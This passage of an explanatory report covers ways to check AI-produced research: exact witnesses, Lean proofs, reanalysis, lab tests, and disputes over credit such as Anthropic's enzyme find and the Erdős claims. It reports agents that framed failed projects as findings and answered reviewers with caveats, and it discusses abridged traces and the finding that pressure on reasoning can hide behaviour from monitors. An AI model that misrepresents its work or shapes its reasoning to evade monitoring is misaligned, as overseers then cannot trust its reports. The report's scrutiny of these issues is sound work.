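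A subagent that reviewed the agent's paper raised the same objection, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The automatic reviewer never recommended acceptance in either project, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither ran a better experiment to answer the question, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A long list of limitations in an agent's paper doesn't show that the agent has dealt with them.

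Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that AI research will soon escape human control. The agents could not stop without producing a paper, which may have encouraged them to present failure as a finding. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced similar weaknesses, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't fully explain them.

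### Testing the leaf agent's explanation

A laboratory can test the leaf agent's explanation by changing the conditions. Eulig's version of this test uses the explanation to predict a result in a setting that the agent did not use to support it. If the filter picks up diseased surfaces, the new classifier should also beat the old one on leaves photographed in a field. If it doesn't, the explanation is less plausible, though poor light could also have removed the advantage.

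This test exposed four of Eulig's seven wrong explanations. Eulig found the other three only by recomputing the measure already known to work, which wouldn't be possible for a new discovery. Eulig also designed both tests after labelling the attempts, so the tests may do worse on new cases. A wrong explanation can still pass either test by making a correct prediction.

Another test is to remove the claimed cause, which here is the leaf surface. The laboratory should cover each leaf in the test photographs with a plain patch and leave the background visible. If the classifier still identifies most of the diseased cases, it isn't relying on the leaves. Ablating the filter instead would show only that the filter matters. The patch test takes minutes because it needs no retraining.

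A rival explanation is most useful when it predicts a different result. The laboratory can photograph healthy leaves on grey cardboard and diseased leaves on a white table. If the filter responds to disease, accuracy should stay about the same, but if it responds to cardboard, the classifier will call many of the healthy leaves diseased. In the other shadow evaluation project, on controlling a language model's personality, the agent made this kind of comparison by giving a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the main claim of its paper.

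It also helps to ask the agent what result would refute its claim, preferably before it runs the experiment, because an agent that answers afterwards can choose a result it already knows did not occur. The leaf agent might answer that it would give up its explanation if the new classifier did no better than the old one on the white table. One working internal signal would refute the claim that no internal signal works, and the agent that made this claim stopped looking for one on the first day.

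### When a working method is enough

Many people who use a method don't need to know why it works. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that "a win is a win", and Eulig accepts that checking results alone is defensible when a method will be used under the same conditions it was tested in. A company that runs a kernel on one type of chip, with inputs of a fixed size, needs correct output in less time, and it loses nothing if the agent is wrong about why the kernel is fast.

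This is a good reply, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. It doesn't cover the leaf classifier, even for the grower who uses cardboard, because someone who puts only diseased leaves on cardboard has already diagnosed them. A kernel that works for one input size may also fail for another. KernelBench could not detect this because it tested each task on a single configuration, so Lange and colleagues built a replacement that varies the inputs and starting values.

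A method without an explanation therefore needs more testing, because only tests can show where it will stop working. Claims about it also have to stay within the tested conditions. Without an explanation, someone can claim that a kernel is 1.5 times faster on an H100 for the inputs tested, but not that the technique makes kernels faster in general, which is the kind of claim scientific papers usually make. The flawed measure of early photons would separate muons from electrons quite well in a detector that only records particles at 10 metres. But a physicist who trusted the agents' explanation and used the measure at 25 metres would learn almost nothing from it.

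## Verifying a result without relying on the log

A reader can check some claims without the agent's log, reasoning or explanation. If an agent reports that 91 is 7 times 13, the reader can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, and the result holds even if the agent invented its whole worklog.

Some results include the data a reader needs to check them, which computer scientists call a witness. Checking takes anywhere from a fraction of a second for a factored number to months for a new drug, and slower checks tend to be less conclusive.

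### Multiplying two factors

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such products as a challenge, including the 270-digit RSA-896. On 19 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher factored it with Claude, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, each 135 digits long. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU would do in 30 years.

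Checking the answer takes one multiplication, which a laptop does almost instantly. A reader can do part of it by hand. The factors end in 7919 and 3489, and 7919 × 3489 = 27,629,391, so their product must end in 9391, as RSA-896 does. The factors begin with the digits 6366067 and 6472182, and 6.366067 × 6.472182 is about 41.2023, which matches the first six digits of RSA-896, 412023. Only the full multiplication proves that the factors are correct, but a made-up pair would almost certainly fail these two tests.

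Weis's page contains no worklog and no method, and this doesn't weaken the result at all.

Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, built a research process around checks of this kind. Their agents produce many possible attacks on published encryption schemes, and almost none pass an exact test. The process never treats a model's output as evidence. Each reported result needs an exact witness and at least one control, a test that would come out differently if the claim were false. In one case, the witness is a pair of printable messages for which a signature scheme computes the same digest, or fingerprint, although different messages should have different digests. Anyone can check this by computing both digests. A suitable control would be to run the same program on two ordinary messages, since a faulty program might report a match for every pair.

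Olejnik and Naskrecki found that eight published constructions fail at settings their designers stated or don't meet claims their designers made. They found no attack on three other targets. A list of failed attacks can't rule out one that nobody tried, so they report these three separately and back each limit they state with a proof.

### Rerunning a recipe

In October 2026, Claude answered a historical question in a form that anyone with a computer can test, whereas answers to such questions usually depend on testimony or old documents.

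The question concerned elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many digital signatures. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of curves in 2000 and published a "seed" for each, a string of 20 bytes that helps determine the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had tried many until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The best-known story was that an NSA employee had made the seeds by scrambling a joke phrase.

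Claude found that the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator long included in Unix systems. As Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the program starts the generator with the current time in seconds since 1970 and draws one byte at a time. Every 20 bytes form a candidate seed. If the resulting curve doesn't meet the requirements, the program moves on to the next 20 bytes.

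Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a new program from this recipe and got the published seeds:

| Curve | Starting time (UTC) | Position of the published seed |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th candidate |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
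| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

The recipe has two adjustable parts, the starting time and the position, but they allow too few combinations to make a lucky match likely. With about 63 million possible starting times, one for each second of 1997 and 1998, and up to 7,026 positions for each, the recipe can produce about 4.4 × 10¹¹ seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible 20-byte strings, so the chance that one of the recipe's seeds would match a given published seed by accident is about one in 3 × 10³⁶.

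This also means nobody needs to know how many failed attempts the log omits. If the leaf agent tries 20 useless filters, one will probably look good by chance. But even if Claude had tried a billion recipes for the seeds, the chance of an accidental match would be only about one in 3 × 10²⁷, and the same recipe matches all five curves.

The recipe yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. For P-256, for example, the 876th candidate also passed. Valsorda calculates that this hardly matters. Even if the agency could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 acceptable candidates, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The one known proposal for planting a weakness through the seed needed 70 bits.

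Valsorda wrote a new program, whereas reviewers who audit a paper's code rerun that code. If a bug in Anthropic's program had produced the match, the new program would be unlikely to contain the same bug.

### Running an attack, or asking the designers

If someone can carry out an attack on an encryption or signature scheme, the attack is easy to check. Many important attacks are too slow to carry out, even though they show that a scheme is weaker than its designers believed.

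HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and according to Ars Technica it had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation. In a signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Anthropic researchers, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much faster way to recover the secret key from the public one. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

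HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a HAWK-256 key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Anyone can check this part of the claim by signing a message with the recovered key and verifying the signature with the public key.

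The versions of HAWK meant for use were HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, not HAWK-256 (The Hacker News, 2026). Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, explains that the attack roughly halves the number of bits of security. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so the loss is enormous, but breaking HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024 would still take more work than any computer can do.

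People therefore had to check the argument for the full-size versions. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size. The new attack finds such a symmetry. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, then proved that an attacker can recover a key by repeatedly finding the shortest vector in a lattice of n/2 + 1 dimensions (257 for HAWK-512), with a modest amount of extra work.

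Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of it appearing on NIST's mailing list. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. The earlier theorem probably sped up the checking, because a reviewer who knew it only had to check that the symmetry existed and that an attacker could find it. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's staff had also verified the result extensively before publication, so the 17 hours don't include all the time people spent checking.

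The withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack works, because the designers had spent years on the scheme, knew it better than anyone, and had a strong motive to look for a mistake in the attack. An endorsement from Anthropic, or from a cryptographer with a competing design, would be weaker evidence.

Anthropic's second result from the same month had no full demonstration. It makes an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. AES normally scrambles data in 10 rounds, and the shortened version uses seven. SC Media notes that the attack needs an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. A reader who can't follow the mathematics has to rely on specialists who can, and a shorter demonstration can test only parts of the argument.

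### Checking a proof with Lean

A referee can take months to read a long mathematical proof and still miss an error, even though everything needed to judge the proof is on the page. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do most of the checking.

The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, regardless of how plausible the step looks or who wrote it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written in Lean is true, unless the kernel has a bug. A bug is unlikely because so many people use the kernel, and other programs can recheck the same proof.

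People still have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the claim in the paper. For example, a paper might claim that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0. This is false in ordinary mathematics, but it can be proved in Lean with x = 0, because Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero as zero to make proofs easier to write. The proof is correct, but the statement it proves is not the one a reader of the paper would understand.

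Definitions can cause the same problem on a larger scale. If an agent defines a class of objects so strictly that the class is empty, it can prove that every member has any property at all. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. An agent under pressure to finish a proof could easily arrive at such a definition without anyone intending it, because the easier statement is the one the checker accepts.

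To check a result formalised in Lean, a reader starts by comparing the formal statement, and every definition it depends on, with the paper. This takes mathematical knowledge, but the statement may be ten lines long when the proof runs to thousands. The reader can prove that at least one familiar object satisfies the definitions, which rules out a theorem about an empty class. The reader should also use Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on. The list will show any axiom the agent added and whether the proof relies on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step. Finally, the reader should check which of the paper's results have formal versions, since an agent may have formalised a minor lemma and left the main theorem in prose.

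People have less to verify when a result comes with a proof that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

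For roughly 325 papers, a reader can start with the statement and let the computer check the steps. For the other 400 or so, someone has to read the proof. People can miss a sign error, for example, because a plus in place of a minus doesn't stand out. Lean would reject a proof in which a step depended on the wrong sign, but it would not catch a wrong sign in the statement if the altered statement were also provable.

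Three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) isn't an estimate of the error rate, because a day is hardly enough time to read one difficult paper. There could be more withdrawals as specialists work through the rest.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If these had been experiments, a reader would worry that the company had published only its luckiest results. But a checked proof is equally valid however many other problems the model failed to solve. The number of failures matters only for judging how capable the model is.

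The results in the unchecked papers are less certain. When a model writes thousands of attempted proofs and someone publishes the ones that look right, this selects for correct proofs but also for errors that are hard to see. A reader therefore has more reason to insist on formal code for a proof from a large search than for one that a single mathematician spent a year on.

### Repeating an analysis of data

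No program can check a conclusion about the world the way Lean checks a theorem. If an agent analyses medical records and concludes that a protein slows a disease, the reader needs to know whether the conclusion follows from those data and whether it is true of other patients.

In an independent reanalysis, a second analyst receives the original data and the question, but not the agent's code or answer, and decides how to clean the data, which cases to exclude and which statistical method to use. If the two analyses agree, the finding probably doesn't depend on a coding error or on one unusual choice. If they disagree, the agent reported its result too confidently, though neither analyst is necessarily wrong.

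Answering the second question requires a held-out test on records from a different hospital, or at least from a later period. Reanalysis of the same data can't replace this test. Ten independent analysts could study the leaf laboratory's photographs and all conclude that the filter works, because the grey cardboard would be in everyone's data.

The best-known test of an agent's data analysis comes from Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Kosmos*. The system works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing the data and searching the literature, and then writes a report in which each statement cites either code or a publication. Independent scientists assessed 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate depended heavily on the type of statement:

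| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or interpretation that combines findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Readers usually care most about a report's synthesis statements, because these contain the discovery. A second analyst can reproduce in an afternoon the finding that a gene is more active in one group of cells, but the claim that this activity explains why the cells die goes beyond any single analysis. About four in ten synthesis statements were wrong or unsupported. Only 19 of the 102 statements were of this kind, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, the overall accuracy of 79.4% is a poor guide to how far a reader can trust a report's conclusion.

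If a conclusion depends on four data-analysis statements, each with an 85.5% chance of being accurate, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are accurate is only about 53%. Someone with limited time should pick the conclusion that matters, list the statements it depends on and check those, rather than sampling the report at random.

Mitchener and colleagues also compared some of Kosmos's findings with earlier human work. Three of the seven discoveries they present match results in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs. This is a good form of independent analysis because the agent's answer could not have influenced the human researchers. Such a comparison is hard to arrange on purpose, though, and even when the results match, the same data could still have misled both the agent and the researchers.

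### Testing a finding in the laboratory

A claim about a drug or a material eventually needs a physical experiment. Cells take days or weeks to grow, a chemical may take a month to arrive, and each measurement needs several repeats and a comparison group. More computing power doesn't speed this up much.

A single experiment gives a less definite answer than a multiplication, because it can make a claim more or less likely but doesn't settle it. For example, a drug can appear to work because the dish was contaminated or because the dye used for the measurement reacts with the drug. It can appear to fail because the dose was too low or the cells were in poor condition.

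Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 100 have the effect it predicts. The experiment detects 80% of the drugs that work and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. It will flag 80 working drugs and 45 useless ones, so a positive result is right 64% of the time. If a second laboratory repeats the test on the flagged drugs, and its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, it will confirm 64 working drugs and about two useless ones. A positive result confirmed by both is then right about 97% of the time. If the second laboratory uses the same contaminated batch of cells, the repeat adds much less confidence.

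One finding that passed a laboratory test came from Robin, a system built by the research organisation FutureHouse. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed from the literature that a drug might help if it made cells at the back of the eye better at engulfing debris, and it suggested drugs to try. People tested them on cells, then Robin analysed the measurements and suggested a further round. In that round, the researchers found that ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, increased the cells' uptake.

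Robin could not have produced this result by writing a convincing report, because the experiment measured how much material the cells took up. But the experiment confirms only that ripasudil increases this uptake in cells in a dish. Only a clinical trial can test the much larger claim that the drug slows the loss of sight in patients. The experiment therefore does not justify a headline that an AI has found a treatment for blindness.

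A reader can apply the same test to any laboratory confirmation by writing down what the researchers measured and what they measured it in, then comparing this with the wording of the claim. It also helps to find out who took the measurements and who analysed them. In the Robin study, people handled the cells but the agent analysed the data, so a second analysis of the raw measurements would be useful.

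### A correct result with an unknown history

A check covers only the claim it tests. The factors of RSA-896 prove that someone factored that number, but not that the same approach threatens RSA-2048, a size in common use that Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers still out of reach for ordinary computers. A correct result also can't show how much the agent did alone, or whether somebody else had found it earlier. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that Claude traced the seeds in under 30 minutes from a prompt that didn't mention the joke phrase. Valsorda's program confirms the seeds, but only Anthropic's records could confirm the time taken or the prompt.

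The factoring record before RSA-896 shows that a result can be verified even when accounts of its method conflict. In early September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". As Hall explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, anyone could confirm this at once with a division. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", apparently as a joke. Hall concluded that the feat seemingly involved no AI, but noted conflicting reports from the account of Devin, Cognition's own AI agent. A later article by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents with helping to set the record.

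## Checking who or what made the discovery, and how

The conflicting accounts of how Eric Lu factored RSA-260 matter to someone who wants to cite the record as evidence of what AI agents can do, but not to someone who only needs the factors. When a company announces a discovery by an agent, it usually also claims that the agent had little human help, that nobody had found the result before, and that the agent found it in a particular way. A correct proof supports none of these claims, because it would be just as correct if a person had supplied it or the agent had copied it from an old paper.

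The same goes for experiments. If the leaf laboratory announced that its agent had thought of the texture filter alone, the former student's comment in the old script could make the announcement false, even if the filter works well.

### What the record has to contain

To judge who deserves the credit, a reader needs five things that a finished paper seldom includes.

| What the reader needs | What it might reveal in the leaf example |
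|---|---|
| Every prompt, including follow-ups and standing instructions | The first prompt listed texture among the things to try |
| Every human intervention | A biologist read ten of the agent's ideas and told it to pursue the fourth |
| The sources the agent consulted | The agent had opened the student's script |
| The failed attempts | Nineteen other agents got the same prompt and found nothing |
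| The name of whoever edited the published account, and what they cut | A press officer removed the passage in which the agent quoted the comment |

Companies often report the number of prompts, but this is a poor measure of human help. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) counts one prompt and four follow-ups, which the company developed with an investment research firm. For another protein design project, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports a protocol prompt of roughly 16,000 words, which can hold much of the expertise that a reader would otherwise credit to the agent. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude analysed a contract laboratory's raw chemistry files after a two-sentence prompt. All of these could be called "a single prompt" or close to it, so readers need the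 full text of the prompts to judge how much people contributed.

Encouragement counts as help too. One of the prompts behind Anthropic's cryptography results, quoted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026), includes the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The "again" suggests that someone had already given this instruction and hadn't liked the result.

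### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science programme, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős left unsolved, called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. The website had listed the problems as open only because Bloom didn't know about those papers.

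A list of the sources GPT-5 had consulted would have exposed this mistake immediately, whereas checking the mathematics would not have, because the solutions were correct. Finding a solution in the literature is a different achievement from working one out, though the search was still useful because it found solutions that Bloom had missed.

A problem is often listed as open only because the person keeping the list hasn't heard of an answer. To check novelty, a reader therefore needs a separate search by someone who knows the field, including the terms that earlier researchers might have used. The agent's statement that it found no earlier work is only as reliable as its search. A log of its searches would also miss any idea that the model can reproduce from training without looking anything up. No search will find another group's unpublished work.

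### Three published accounts of an AI's reasoning

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a new solution to a problem Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which make eight pairs an inch apart in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

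Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In his grids the number of pairs grows as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. OpenAI (2026) explains that an internal model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, so the exponent stays at 1.014 or higher however large n gets.

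Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI also released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. According to Scientific American, outside experts had seen only the edited version, not the original output.

If the editors cut passages without rewriting the rest, the abridged trace shows some of the ideas the model wrote down on the way to the proof, but can't establish that it never wrote down others. This matters for credit because Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who wrote a commentary for OpenAI, noticed very similar ideas in the literature that the model hadn't credited. She told Scientific American that a human who knew those results and didn't cite them would be guilty of professional malpractice. If the full trace mentions one of those papers, the model had the source available and left it out. If it doesn't, the model may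 have absorbed the idea in training or worked it out afresh. If only the abridged trace is available and it doesn't mention the papers, all three explanations remain possible, because the mention could have been cut.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Scientific American reports that the OpenAI team asked the model whether Erdős was right. Most experts believed he was, and Wood thinks this belief held them back. A neutral question doesn't suggest an answer, but a prompt that hinted at a counterexample would have supplied a clue that mathematicians had lacked for 80 years. OpenAI states that it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not targeted this one. That supports the claim of autonomy, but it doesn't show how many of the other problems the model failed to solve.

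In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by an internal version of Astra to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. There had been no progress on the main result in each for at least a decade. The release included formal proofs in Lean, a paper, and a document in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish.

A reconstruction like this can be an excellent explanation of a proof, and a mathematician might well prefer it to hundreds of pages of raw reasoning. But it is weaker than an excerpt as a history, because a model has chosen the words as well as the passages. A model asked how a proof came together is likely to write a story that leads to the proof, and could easily leave out an abandoned approach that suggested the key step. A reader can check that a step in the story appears in the Lean proof, but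 not that the original model thought of it at that point or for that reason. Medawar made the same complaint about scientific papers.

Willison, a software developer, considered this "a decent level of transparency" but wanted to see the prompts. He also pointed out that OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000 but didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. If the model had attempted 100 problems to solve these ten, each solution could have cost up to $20,000.

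The third account comes from chemistry. In June 2026 OpenAI and molecule.one announced that GPT-5.4, working with molecule.one's automated laboratory, had found that the compound TEMPO raises the yield of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction used to make certain drugs. They later published an abridged trace of 9,574 words. Jastrzebski's *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* describes how the trace marks where chemists guided the work.

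The chemists began with prompts asking whether a given general strategy could improve a given class of reaction. GPT-5.4 then generated and ranked proposals in three phases. After each phase, the chemists reviewed a short list of the best-ranked proposals and wrote a prompt to steer the model. After the first phase, for example, they told it to keep the range of starting materials fixed. It then looked for different reaction conditions, which was one of the steps that led to TEMPO. A note at the top of each part of the trace describes what the chemists contributed.

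The trace also shows that GPT-5.4 suggested TEMPO as a way to learn about the reaction's mechanism and doubted that it would improve the yield. The laboratory ran about 10,000 experiments in two cycles, and the results showed that it did. Jastrzebski thinks that with fewer experiments the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery.

From this a reader can divide the credit with some confidence. The chemists chose the general direction and narrowed the search, the model picked the compound, and the experiments showed what it was good for. GPT-5.4 did not predict the improvement. That the account includes the model's doubts is not a strong reason to trust it more, because Jastrzebski led the project for molecule.one and the account gives much of the credit to molecule.one's laboratory. The trace is also abridged, so a reader has to trust that the editors marked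 every intervention.

| | Unit distance disproof | Ten proofs | Chan–Lam coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the account | Abridged reasoning trace | A model's reconstruction from unpublished traces | Abridged reasoning trace with notes on human guidance |
| What a reader can infer | Some of the ideas the model wrote down | How the proof works, and a plausible route to it | Which decisions came from chemists and which from the model |
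| What remains open | Whether the cuts include sources or dead ends | The real order of the ideas, the prompts and the number of failures | Whether the notes cover every intervention |

All three accounts also share the limits of any reasoning trace, which may omit what actually influenced the model.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

The best-known argument over credit began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. In *Claude discovers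 a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company wrote that Claude had found it "autonomously" and "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a single research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input. The agents recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters and filed 19 reports for people to read. An agent found ART during a side investigation, when it was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, the agent counted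 the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same pattern, and searched for earlier papers on it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist from the University of Copenhagen, recognised the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which cites a New York Times report, Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. The team also regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

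Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Some headlines went further, such as Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), which refers to a "stolen scientific discovery".

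Mestre's team may have known about the system first, but Anthropic may still have been first to describe it publicly, and the two may have found it independently. Coincidence is quite plausible, because other specialists had come close. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." That remark weakens both the claim of novelty and the case for a leak, since it suggests that a competent search could find the system without help from Mestre's chats.

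Bot Mutiny compared Anthropic's descriptions of how people guided the work, and they don't quite agree. In the announcement, Anthropic said its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Its technical report describes a second phase, after the automated search, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These statements are compatible if the claim of autonomy covers only the moment when an agent flagged the repeats. But someone who read only the announcement would not learn that people had directed part of the analysis. People also received 19 reports, and choosing which one to pursue takes judgement.

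The session transcripts could settle much of this. Mestre's suspicion about the first phase would be wrong if the research brief didn't mention repeats or large phages and nobody wrote to the agents during the 21.5 hours. In the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite the transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. It is unclear whether outsiders can read those transcripts. The detailed accounts by Constantin and Bot Mutiny describe a blog post and a technical report but don't mention a released log. A quotation such as "by eye" is some evidence, but Anthropic selected it.

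Yoon and colleagues also report that specific signals inside Mythos 5 respond to repeated DNA. This evidence doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about itself, and it makes it more believable that the model noticed the pattern without a hint. The model may also have learned something about these enzymes in training, and even a complete log of the search couldn't rule that out, because a log starts when the run starts.

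Only someone with access to the training data could test Anthropic's denial directly. An outside auditor could search the data for text from the Copenhagen team's unpublished drafts and the team's descriptions of the repeats. The nickname would be a poor search term, since a jumbotron is also a large stadium screen. Finding nothing wouldn't fully prove the denial, but it would be much stronger evidence than a company's assurance. There is no public evidence that the denial is false.

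Some biologists raised the more basic objection that ART isn't much of a discovery yet. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that biologists can often spot odd groups of genes and repeats fairly easily, and that a real discovery explains what such a system does. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active. In a version of the announcement dated 28 October, Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown.

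Harrington's objection to the word "discovery" is fair, but it can make the work sound more trivial than it was. The same MIT Technology Review article accepts that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. On the public evidence, it is reasonable to say that Claude agents flagged an unusual genetic system that nobody had described in print, but not that Claude independently discovered what a new enzyme system does, because nobody knows what it does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed Anthropic's report, described the finding in suitably modest terms, as "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation.

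### Why companies withhold raw traces

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw traces from users and explained why. It wanted to monitor the traces for signs of misbehaviour, so it did not want to train the model to keep them polite or compliant with its content rules, and it did not want to show users traces produced without that training. It also cited competitive advantage. A rival can train its own model on the traces and cheaply copy some of the original model's abilities. Anthropic has said it uses summaries to prevent misuse.

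These are serious reasons not to publish every trace, but much less convincing reasons to keep the traces of a famous discovery from everyone outside the company. Three reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement can't easily train a rival model. The concern about monitoring is even a reason to prefer private review. If a company expects the public to read its model's reasoning, it has a motive to train the reasoning to look good, and Google's accidental penalty showed how such pressure can hide behaviour without stopping it.

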